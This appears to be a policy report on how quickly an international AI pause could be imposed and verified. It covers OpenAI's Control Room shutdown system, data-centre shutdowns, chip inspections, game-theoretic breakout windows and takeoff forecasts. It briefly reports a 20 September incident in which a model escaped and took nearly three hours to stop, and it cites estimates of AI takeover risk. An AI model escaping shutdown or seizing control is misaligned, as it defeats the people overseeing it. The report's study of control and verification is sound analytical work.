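The check takes place where the models run, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This matters for large jobs, such as one in which OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on a mathematical problem, because nobody could stop that many by hand. Model output also stops if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while its public services have a separate means of shutdown.

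The 35 seconds begin only when someone, or the monitoring system, decides to intervene. By TechSpot's timings, a person acknowledged the alert about 18 minutes after the 20 September escape began. An immediate order through Control Room would have ended the run within 19 minutes instead of almost three hours. OpenAI announced Control Room about seven weeks after that failed shutdown, though it may have started building it earlier.

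Control Room acts on work in which a model produces output. This includes reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts. Control Room may not cover pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns by predicting existing text, since OpenAI doesn't list it among the work the system connects. A company can cancel a pretraining run by ordinary means, but that might take longer than 35 seconds. In either case the model stays saved on disk, and the company can resume as quickly as it stopped.

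### Hours to days: turning off a data centre

Turning off the chips stops every kind of AI work at once. An operator who wants to restart later would save the state of each training run, shut down the servers and keep the cooling on until the servers were no longer hot. For a large site, this would probably take hours. Cutting the electricity supply from outside could take longer to have any effect, because large data centres have batteries and diesel generators, often with fuel for a day or more. Many data centres also serve hospitals, banks and other customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI, so officials would have to know which parts of the building to turn off.

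It isn't clear who could order a shutdown in the United States. A company can shut down its own data centre, and a cloud provider can usually suspend a customer, but the federal government seems to have no power designed for this purpose. Amodei's November proposal would create one by letting the government block dangerous training runs. Until Congress passes something similar, a president would have to rely on emergency laws written for other purposes, such as a 1934 act that lets the government take control of communications facilities in wartime.

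Companies could challenge such an order in court. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them, and the government gave the mills back. Eight weeks is almost as long as the nuclear powers took to arrange their 1958 test moratorium, so even an unlawful order might last long enough for an interim deal. But a judge could suspend the order within days, and a president who had lost in court would find it harder to try again.

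Some of the equipment needed to force a shutdown may exist for other reasons. A 2025 Texas law requires new large electricity users, including data centres, to be able to disconnect when the grid is short of power. The same switches would work for a pause, but the state would need a new law to use them that way.

Chinese officials shut down much of the country's bitcoin mining in 2021. On 18 June, the province of Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected bitcoin mines, which are buildings full of specialised computers, by 20 June. Other provinces issued similar orders, and the world's bitcoin computing power fell by about half between mid-May and early July. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China's share of that power was zero in July and August but more than a fifth by September. Some miners had evidently restarted in secret, or had kept running and hidden their location.

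Bitcoin mines are easier to move and hide than frontier data centres, so an AI shutdown would probably be harder to evade than a mining ban. Still, a government with strong powers took two days to cut electricity to the known mines, and after three months it hadn't eliminated the hidden ones.

### Weeks to months: declaring and counting

Inspectors need a list of data centres if they are to check more than a few famous ones. Each government would declare its sites and the number of chips in each, and the other would check this against independent evidence. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes starting with the chipmakers, since only a few companies make advanced AI chips. They would hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors would subtract the chips in declared sites from the chips sold and look for the rest, with satellite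 images and electricity data as a further check.

Arms control treaties suggest how long the first round of declarations and inspections would take. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members 30 days to declare their stocks. New START allowed 45 days for the first exchange of data and let inspections begin after 60. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors finished checking the opening declarations within 90 days of its entry into force. In all three cases, the governments had agreed beforehand on what to declare.

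An AI agreement would also need to define the smallest cluster it covers. Regulatory proposals often cite a computing speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, according to Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s. All the AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 could fill roughly 200 clusters of that size, and inspectors could visit 200 sites within weeks. Under the MIRI draft, the limit outside monitored facilities is 16 H100s, and the same chips could fill more than a million groups of that size.

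Scher and colleagues would find chip clusters through supply records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors could monitor a large data centre in place, but owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips to a site with enough power and cooling, so the draft allows up to two years for the smallest clusters.

Once inspectors are inside a site, they can check it by eye quickly. Pretraining a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly over special high-speed network equipment, while running a finished model requires only a small group of chips. If inspectors see that the racks aren't connected to one another with this equipment, they know the site can't efficiently pretrain a frontier model. If a site has 100,000 chips in racks of 72, and one inspector needs five minutes per rack, ten inspectors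 could check all of the roughly 1,400 racks in about twelve hours.

A check on cables would reveal almost nothing about the company's software, which makes it easier to accept. But the site could still run experiments on training methods and generate the attempts that models learn from in reinforcement learning. The check would therefore suit a ban on large pretraining runs better than a halt to all frontier research.

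### Years: controls inside the chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include the founder of PauseAI, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that combines three kinds of intervention. They say it would fail if any one of the three were removed. Each kind needs different preparation.

Regulatory interventions limit who may make, buy or use advanced chips, through export controls, production quotas and licences. Governments have to pass the laws and give an agency enough staff to enforce them. Traceability means following chips from the factory to the user, which requires a register of chips, a record of each change of owner, and sellers who check their customers' identities. Technical interventions limit what the hardware can do. A chip might stop after a set number of operations unless its owner obtains a new licence, or it might exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips.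 Such limits need new or modified hardware, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of it isn't ready.

They use taxes to explain how the parts fit together. A tax code sets the rate, employers withhold the money before workers are paid, and auditors later look for evasion. A limit built into a chip resembles withholding because it prevents the violation. An inspection that leads to a fine resembles an audit, and the training run may be over before the fine is imposed. That delay is a good reason to want controls in the chips if a single violation could be catastrophic.

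The controls would spread only as fast as new chips. Suppose that from some date every new AI chip in the world has them, and that no old chip wears out. If the stock of computing power grows by a factor of g each year, the share of it with controls after t years is 1 − 1/gᵗ. If g is 3.3, which matches the average since 2022, the share after one year is 70%.

| Assumption about chip production | Share with controls after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
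|---|---|---|---|
| Stock grows 3.3-fold a year | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| Stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| Production stays at the past year's level | 41% | 58% | 68% |
| Production stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row's apparently encouraging result depends on the rapid growth in computing that a pause might be meant to stop. The third row assumes the stock had been growing 3.3-fold a year until then. A pause that halted chip production would leave the world with only its old, uncontrolled chips.

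Even in the first row, there are as many uncontrolled chips after three years as on the first day, although they make up only 3% of the total by then. Inspectors would still have to find and watch the old chips, or the owners would have to destroy them.

Someone also has to design the controls, test them against attack and get them into production. If this takes two years and the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, the world will have about eleven times as many uncontrolled chips when the first controlled ones go on sale as it had at the time of the decision. The controls would not cover 91% of the stock until four years after the decision. With a median forecast of 24 months, they would arrive too late to start a pause, though they could make a long one easier to maintain.

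Controls that run as software on existing chips could spread sooner. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that can report roughly where its chips are. But buyers may not trust such features. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip had a hidden way to track it or shut it down, which Nvidia denied. Chinese companies are unlikely to accept American controls, and American companies would be just as wary of Huawei's, so both governments would probably have to test the design together.

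### Proving it to a rival

A complete shutdown is easier to prove than a partial one. A large data centre uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat, so power records and satellites can show that it has shut down. But a coordinated pause would let companies keep serving their existing models, so the chips would stay on. From outside, a data centre serving an existing model looks much like one training a new model. To tell them apart, the rival needs access to the site or its records.

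Governments could use several checks as soon as they had a deal. They already have satellites and spies, and they could demand sales records from chipmakers and electricity data from power companies. Inspectors could visit the best-known sites and examine the network equipment. The companies' own logs already record how much computing power each job used. METR and Redwood Research, which examined OpenAI's internal systems this year, have shown that outsiders can find problems a company has missed, although the company had invited them and they didn't face a hostile government.

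These checks provide much more information about declared sites than undeclared ones. Epoch AI's high and low estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100s. One percent of that difference is 13,000 chips, enough to exceed MIRI's training cap within days. Better records could narrow the range, but accounting alone is unlikely to find every cluster of 13,000 chips.

United Nations inspectors struggled to rule out hidden weapons programmes in Iraq, despite very broad rights of access. They arrived in 1991, and Iraq concealed its biological weapons programme from them until 1995. By 2003 Iraq no longer had such weapons but couldn't convince the United States of that. AI data centres need far more power than a biological laboratory, so they should be easier to find. Even so, a government might be able to confirm within days that the ten largest sites had stopped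 and still be unsure years later whether others existed. How much doubt is acceptable during a pause depends on how far a hidden project could get before the other side noticed.

### Simple inspection or advanced verification

Supporters of a pause disagree about whether to develop better technology for these checks before a deal. This technology would let one country confirm what another's chips are doing without seeing its trade secrets. Some supporters think neither government would admit inspectors without that protection. They also expect a determined state to tamper with any monitoring system on its own territory, so they want years of research to make the systems robust.

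AI Frontiers argues for starting without it. Its proposal, whole-lab inspection, would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's frontier companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but not change anything. Companies already keep most of this information, and inspectors could use AI agents to search it for suspicious activity. They could also question employees and visit the data centres.

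Inspectors with this much access could enforce rules that can't be checked by counting chips or cables. To prevent AI systems from designing their own successors, they could examine the jobs that use the most computing power, limit how long agents work without supervision, and stop agents from starting training runs. They could also allow training that makes a model harder to misuse but forbid training that makes it generally more capable, measuring the model before and after to distinguish the two.

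The proposal would expose nearly everything a company knows. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets leak anyway, because employees change jobs and talk freely inside the company, and foreign intelligence services can bribe insiders or break into networks. This is partly convincing. Spies probably obtain a good deal, but less than the proposal would reveal, and a company that doubts its rivals have its best methods won't want to hand them over. If the deal later collapsed, the country that had been ahead would have lost some of its lead.

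AI Frontiers also points out that American and Russian inspectors counted nuclear warheads by hand on each other's bases for more than two decades. But the two countries had been rivals for about forty years before the INF Treaty first let inspectors in, so the precedent is better evidence that simple inspection works than that governments will agree to it quickly.

Advanced methods helped arms control too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives joint American and Soviet work on verification as an example. In August and September 1988, scientists from each country measured an underground nuclear test at the other's site. The treaty limiting the size of such tests, which the two governments had signed in 1974, entered into force in 1990 with much stronger verification rules.

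Scher and colleagues would use both approaches in sequence. Inspectors would first have continuous physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant controls, which would later allow more uses with fewer visits. Scher and colleagues also warn that monitoring will get harder the longer it is delayed, as chips spread to more places and the supply chain becomes less concentrated.

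That sequence seems right for the first months of a pause, because the chips already in use lack such controls and only people can watch them. What to prepare now depends on which work money could speed up later. After a deal, governments could quickly hire thousands of inspectors and programmers, as advocates of a crisis deal expect, but they couldn't add hardware controls to chips that companies had already bought. At 3.3-fold annual growth, each year's delay in designing those controls more than triples the number of chips that inspectors would have to watch by other means. The early research is therefore most valuable for hardware, and for software close enough to working that inspectors could use it soon after a deal.

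The times below are rough. Those for whole-lab inspection and chip controls are guesses, since no two governments have tried either.

| Mechanism | Preparation time | Time to act | Degree of proof to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central halt of model output | Weeks to months; OpenAI has a system in place | 35 seconds from the order | None without access to the company's systems |
| Turning off a data centre | None if the owner agrees; otherwise possibly a new law | Hours to two days | Strong at known sites |
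| Satellite images, power data and chip sales records | Little, if companies hand over the records | Days to weeks | Good for finding large sites; weak on what running chips do |
| Declaring sites and counting chips | Months to agree definitions | One to three months; up to two years for small clusters | Good for declared chips; weak for smuggled ones |
| Inspecting network equipment by eye | An agreement on access | About a day per large site | Strong against large pretraining runs at that site; weak against other research |
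| Whole-lab inspection | An agreement on access, and trained inspectors | Weeks | Strong for declared companies; weak for hidden projects |
| Controls in new chips | Perhaps two years | One to three more years for 70% to 97% coverage, if growth stays fast | Potentially strong for new chips; none for old ones |

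## How much time remains if one side secretly resumes

Inspectors may never be certain that nobody has kept a hidden cluster running. A pause can survive some doubt if a hidden project would need a long time to make significant progress, because the other side could find it and respond in that time. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran built their agreement around this idea.

### Keeping Iran a year from a bomb

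Before its nuclear deal, Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. Under the terms in the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, it would need at least a year, and this would hold for at least ten years. This interval, called breakout time, is how long a party that abandons the limits would need to reach the forbidden capability. Engineers could calculate it from the number and type of Iran's centrifuges and its starting stock of uranium. To lengthen it to a year, Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 and its low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300.

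*12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, a National Interest article written during the negotiations, explains that inspectors would use part of the year to detect a violation and other governments would use the rest to respond. As the title suggests, not everyone thought a year was long enough.

The one-year figure covered only the time needed to make the material for a bomb. Building the weapon would take several more months or longer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. More importantly, the figure applied only if Iran used its declared facilities, and American intelligence thought Iran was more likely to use a secret site. To make a secret site harder to supply, the deal let inspectors monitor uranium mills and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Chip sales records would serve the same purpose in an AI agreement.

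The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. By December 2020 its breakout time was down to three or four months, according to the Arms Control Association (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) cites an American estimate of "probably less than one week" by May 2025. American officials thought that even a return to the limits would not have restored the full year, because Iran had learned from running better centrifuges. An AI pause could have the same trouble, because researchers will still remember the training methods they found with a cluster after governments take it apart.

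Inspectors left Iran after American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025. A year later they still couldn't inspect the affected sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). A government that bombs a suspicious data centre should expect inspectors to lose access too.

### Two to three years from dangerous AI

In September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, one advocate of a pause proposed setting AI limits in the same way. Governments would set the limit at a level from which a skilled and well-funded team would still need two to three years to build dangerous AI, defined as AI that can improve itself without human help or can help someone attack people with a biological weapon.

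The real target is one year, which the author thinks would give slow institutions time to react. Aiming for three years provides a margin for error, since governments would still have a year if their estimate were three times too long. The same mistake with a one-year target would leave them four months.

AI needs a wider safety margin than uranium because progress in AI speeds up further progress. Having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't make the rest faster to enrich, but a better AI model helps researchers build its successor, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system takes less time than the fifth before it. A pause may therefore have to prohibit some models that are harmless in themselves because they are too close to a dangerous one.

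The author thought that AI was only one to two years from improving itself without human help, so a freeze at today's frontier would leave too little time. Companies would have to delete their best models, including GPT-6, or give up many of their chips. Deletion would only set everyone back to the best model that anyone can download, which the author placed six to eight months behind the frontier. That would extend the one to two years to 18 to 32 months, so deletion alone might not reach even the lower end of the target.

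Under the proposal, governments could trade one limit against another, allowing a stronger model in return for fewer chips. If someone published a more efficient training method, governments would lower the permitted level again. That flexibility seems necessary, but it depends on estimating an AI project's breakout time, which can't be calculated from a hardware inventory alone. The estimate requires a forecast of how fast AI will improve, which is subject to the same uncertainty that makes the pause hard to time.

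### Why a follower takes longer than its lag

Gan uses a nearer target and measures how long one of two paused countries, after secretly resuming, would need to catch up with the one that is still paused.

A country that leaves an agreement openly gives some warning. The 1991 START treaty, as Finke notes, required six months' notice of withdrawal. If a country resumes secretly, the other side has no warning until someone finds out.

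In Gan's model, the follower advances by its own research and by copying the leader. Suppose its own research moves at a steady speed. It then catches a leader that has stopped after T months, where

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, and u = δG / a.

*G* is the gap in capability on the day the leader stops, and *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month. The follower's own research adds *a* to its capability each month. *u* compares the follower's progress from copying with its progress from research at the start. ln is the natural logarithm.

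If a follower is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up, the formula fits with u at about 3.9 and δ at about 13%. In the first month, the follower's research closes 3.4% of the original gap and copying closes about 13%, together roughly a sixth. At that speed it would catch up in six months, but copying slows as there is less left to copy. After six months, about 31% of the gap remains and copying closes only 4% of the original gap a month, so closing the rest takes another six months.

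The twelve-month catch-up time is a guess from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months. For catching up to take a year, copying would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, or 58% if it is eight.

The leader has to finish two things before the follower draws level. It has to detect the secret work, which takes D months, and then restart its own, which takes ℓ months. It keeps its lead if

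D + ℓ < T.

If the pause is due to end before the leader could respond anyway, the time left in the pause replaces D + ℓ.

The response window is the time one party has to detect and answer another's secret advance before losing its position. If the window is twelve months and inspectors find the secret project after ten, the leader can still respond in time if it can restart within two months.

### Why the window shrinks

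Ten months is soon enough only at the start of the pause. Chip factories keep running, and Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months, slightly faster than Epoch AI's estimate of seven months for the world. Each extra chip adds less to research, so in the model a country's research capacity doubles only once a year. Neither country uses that capacity to improve its AI models while it complies, but one that starts cheating a year into the pause has twice as much research capacity as one that cheats on the first day.

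Doubling a in the formula above halves u and cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2. Gan's full model, in which the follower's research also accelerates while catching up, gives 8.61 months, and 5.74 months after two years of pause.

Now suppose the secret project begins in month 12 of the pause, and inspectors again find it after ten months. The follower caught up after 8.61 months, about six weeks before anyone noticed, even though the inspectors were just as quick as before and the two countries looked just as far apart when the cheating began.

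An agreement could deal with this by tightening the standard over time. By the start of the third year, detection and response together would have to take less than 5.74 months. The agreement could also schedule an earlier restart, so that a cheater wouldn't have time to catch up.

### What deters a secret advance

A wide window doesn't by itself make anyone comply. Gan sets up a game in which each country either pauses or advances and gets the following value from the outcome.

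| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| **This country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **This country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

A country that nobody is watching does better by advancing, whatever the other country does. So both advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

The values assume that surviving is worth 1 to each country and controlling the future is worth 4, which they split evenly unless one breaks away and the other doesn't respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's value, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 90% of 3 (1 for surviving and 2 for half of the control), minus 0.2, which is 2.5.

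Monitoring changes the choice because a country caught in time loses its head start. Its rival restarts, since racing is worth more to it than the 0.6 it gets by waiting, and both are back in the race at 1.0. A country that secretly advances therefore gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is. If the chance of getting caught is 32%, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as complying. If the chance is higher, cheating is worth less than complying.

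To work out what that percentage requires of inspectors, Gan describes monitoring by its intensity, m, the average number of times a month that it would expose an ongoing project. The chance that a project stays hidden for w months is e^(−mw). A 32% chance of exposure requires mw to equal 0.383, so with a window of twelve months, m must be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret project. Halving the window doubles the required m.

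There is also a limit to what countries will pay for monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from a mutual pause (2.5 instead of 1.0), and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 times m. If m is above 0.056, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth, and neither country will sign.

The pause can hold only while the intensity needed for deterrence is below the maximum the countries will accept. The two are equal when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to this length in month 18.9 of the pause.

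| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, inspectors could still deter a secret advance, but both countries would rather race for 1.0 than pay for the inspectors. Even before then, the game doesn't guarantee a pause, because both countries will advance if each expects the other to.

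### What cheaper monitoring and a faster response would gain

Cheaper monitoring makes the pause last much longer. The table shows when support for the pause ends at three levels of monitoring cost, depending on how long the leader needs to restart after learning of a secret advance.

| Cost of monitoring | Critical window | Pause can hold until, if restarting is immediate | If restarting takes one month | If restarting takes two months |
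|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.45 months | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| As assumed | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double | 13.79 months | Never | Never | Never |

Gan considers a 36-month pause. In the top row, the game stops applying at month 31.8 because a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart.

Under the assumptions used here, each month the leader takes to restart shortens the pause by about four months. This restart time covers everything between a finding and the resumption of research, including any argument about whether the evidence is good enough. A government could save time by settling in advance what counts as a breach and by keeping its research teams together, though keeping them ready would also make it easier for that government to cheat.

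### How far to trust the dates

Month 18.9 isn't an estimate of how long a real pause would last. Gan calls the payoffs and the cost of monitoring illustrative, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The speed of takeoff and the follower's lag are also illustrative. It seems safer to conclude that a cheater needs less and less time as long as computing power grows during a pause.

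The standard of deterrence is also fairly weak, since a secret advance still has a 68% chance of success at the threshold. Those odds make cheating unprofitable for a government that weighs them as Gan does, but a reckless government, or one that thinks it can hide better than average, might still try. A rival with so much to lose would probably want better odds. Cutting the cheater's chance to 10% on the first day would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country 5.2 for a gain of 1.5. If both spent the most they were willing to, the chance would still be 51%.

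The 10%, 20% and 40% risks of catastrophe also matter. They are lower than those in the takeoff scenario that supplies the rest of the model, where a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that risk, a leader that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race that will probably kill everyone, and because the rival knows this, the threat to restart doesn't deter it. The threat works only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and by month 10.4 monitoring costs too much. If a race carries only a 28% risk, the threat works from the start, but the pause is worth so little that support ends within days. A pause is therefore hard to sustain whether governments are very afraid of a race or fairly unconcerned about one.

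Gan also assumes that a country loses its position as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day does pass it if the leader never responds, but the leader restarts on schedule in month 36 and still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first, in month 39.6. This follower therefore has little reason to cheat unless it could do something decisive with a temporary lead, such as launch a cyberattack that cripples its rival.

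### When the rivals are nearly equal

The window is twelve months mostly because the follower depends on copying. Gan's follower does about as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would support. A follower equally far behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the assumed cost, no agreement between two such countries could begin. At half that cost, one could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

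China, with roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, is between these cases. In the model, research capacity rises with the square root of computing power, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips has about a third of its research capacity. Gan finds that support for the pause ends in month 8.0 if the follower has 27% of the leader's research capacity and in month 2.5 if it has 42%. The comparison is loose, since neither country puts all its chips into frontier research, but it suggests that 18.9 months is too long an estimate for the United States and China.

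If the countries are also level in capability, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, so the window is zero and no amount of monitoring is enough. Gan therefore asks how large a lead a cheater would need to do anything decisive. If six months is enough, a pause can't hold at all. If it takes 12 months of full-speed progress, the pause can hold until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. The size of a decisive lead is as much a military question as a technical one, and the two governments may well answer it differently.

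### Slowing the clock

An agreement could make the window shrink more slowly by restricting chip production, because extra computing power makes a late cheater faster. In Gan's model, support would end in month 18.9 if computing power doubled every six months, but in month 10.9 if it doubled every three. To stop the window from shrinking at all, the agreement would also have to restrict research on algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose.

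Idle chips, which the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder", are also dangerous because they could enable a very fast takeoff if the agreement fell apart. The group's Plan A, whose pause is meant to last five years, proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard. The promise to destroy chips has the same weakness as the promise to restart research, because each side has to believe the other would carry it out.

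Both countries could also make the pause worth more by committing to the same safety research and letting inspectors verify it. Catastrophe would then be less likely while they comply, and a country that cheated would lose that benefit. Gan estimates that matching the follower's safety research to the leader's would cut the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third. If the 10% risk in the game falls by the same proportion, to 6.8%, the critical window shrinks to 5.44 months and the pause can hold until month 25.5. Verifying the research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the gain remains unless that cost rises by more than 27%.

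## How quickly AI could go from automating research to surpassing experts

AI doing AI research would be the clearest sign that AI is nearing the level a pause is meant to prevent. The time left after that sign is roughly the takeoff period, which runs from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. The AI Futures Project's central estimates of this period range from 9 to 18 months, though its forecasters don't rule out more than a decade.

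### How AI research can speed itself up

A better model helps researchers build its successor, but experiments limit this feedback because they take time and chips. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for thinking and coding and five for waiting on experiments. An AI that did all the thinking and coding instantly would only double the pace. To speed the project up further, it would have to choose better experiments or run them with less time or fewer chips. Staff who thought and coded 1.7 times as fast would speed the project up by only 26%. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold increase in a company's overall pace much more significant than a 1.7-fold increase in its employees' productivity. They estimate that AI now increases Anthropic's overall pace 1.7-fold.

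Experts disagree about how far the feedback will go. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, perhaps with a rapid acceleration. Others see it as a mundane extension of researchers' existing software tools.

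### Why the second half takes three months

Gan places capability on a scale from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. With the same chips, research goes ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom, but its speed rises only with the square root of computing power. The whole takeoff period lasts 18 months, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project.

Progress is slow at first and then accelerates. AI covers just over 1% of the scale in the first month and about a quarter of it in the last. It has come only 18% of the way after nine months and reaches the halfway point around month 15. If governments set their trigger there, they have about three months to make a pause take effect.

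Gan also runs the model with a 36-month takeoff. The halfway point then comes at about month 32, leaving about four months. Doubling the length of takeoff adds only about five weeks of warning at halfway, because nearly all the extra time falls in the slow early stretch. The table gives the months left at other points on the scale, with a 9-month takeoff for comparison.

| Share of the scale covered when the trigger goes off | 9-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
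|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 months left | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 75% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

On the 18-month path, the halfway trigger leaves three months. That would be enough time for companies that had already agreed terms to stop together, and barely enough for governments to reach the fastest kind of interim deal. An interim deal that took twelve months would need a trigger at 10%, and treaty talks would have to start before the Automated Coder arrived.

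Nobody can measure a real model directly on Gan's scale, so a real trigger would also have some measurement error. If evaluators on the 18-month path underestimated capability by ten points, they would raise the alarm at 60% instead of 50%, with two months left instead of three. Delay is dangerous at this stage because Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the scale. If a pause took effect two months after the halfway point, the world would already have been exposed to about half of the total danger.

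The feedback and the growing supply of chips contribute about equally to this acceleration. With the same starting speed but no new chips after the first day, takeoff would last about 32 months instead of 18, and AI would reach the halfway point with almost eight months left. With new chips but no feedback, takeoff would last about 30 months, with nine months left at the halfway point. Stopping chip deliveries early in takeoff could therefore more than double the warning from a halfway trigger.

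If a leading country pauses alone, it does best to pause at once in the 18-month case and to wait until month 14.8 in the slower, 36-month case. Even by then, AI has covered only about 8% of the scale.

### The case for a fast takeoff

The AI Futures Project's estimates come from a simulation with many uncertain inputs, such as how quickly AI's research taste improves. Different forecasters' medians range from 9 to 18 months and their 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so each gives some weight to a takeoff slow enough for a treaty. *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025, is at the fast end. In it, AI goes from superhuman coding in March 2027 to superintelligence in December.

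In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues reran the simulation and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Partly on that basis, they now give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They don't expect a Superhuman AI Researcher until 2027, so they evidently think the last part of takeoff could take only months. The result depends heavily on one measurement at one company, and they call their analysis of why the earlier model went wrong highly preliminary.

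They also cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if there is a software-only singularity. In a software-only singularity, AI improves its own software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips.

Whether progress can accelerate once AI automates research depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so software that is twice as efficient produces twice as much research. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. With *r* at 1.5, if the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 4.8 and the third 3.8. With *r* at 0.7 and the same first doubling, the second takes eight months and the third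 eleven, so progress slows down. If experiments hold the research back, doubling efficiency less than doubles the research, and *r* has to be higher for progress to accelerate.

Davidson's figure of one year therefore applies only if the condition holds. Someone who thinks the condition has a 50% chance of holding, and treats a year as the median time to superintelligence if it does, would get about a 25% chance of superintelligence within a year by this route.

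Paul Christiano gives a slightly higher figure. He invented the standard method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking as a private citizen. The podcaster Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. He puts the chance of an actual takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). So he seems to think AI would take over in roughly a third of the cases where it could.

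Christiano supports his figures with a concrete scenario, but they are judgements, and other experts could reasonably reach different ones. They are still notable because he used to be known for expecting a gradual takeoff. In 2018 he thought the world economy would probably double over four years before it ever doubled in one.

He also thinks companies could lose the ability to pause before AI surpasses experts. According to Patel, he wants them to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a model during takeoff, and American companies could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. In the last section's terms, a theft would cut the follower's lag to almost nothing and leave no response window.

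### The case for a slower one

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. AI had automated some components, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

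That finding fits the ten-week example, in which automating the coding doesn't speed up the experiments. It also fits a fast takeoff that has barely begun, since even Gan's 18-month path looks almost steady in its early months.

Google's position may have shifted since. In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been describing newer models, or using a looser standard than the report's. AI can be a major factor in a company's progress without making that progress faster than before. The article also links self-improvement to a quicker release schedule, but a company can release models more often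 without their capabilities growing faster.

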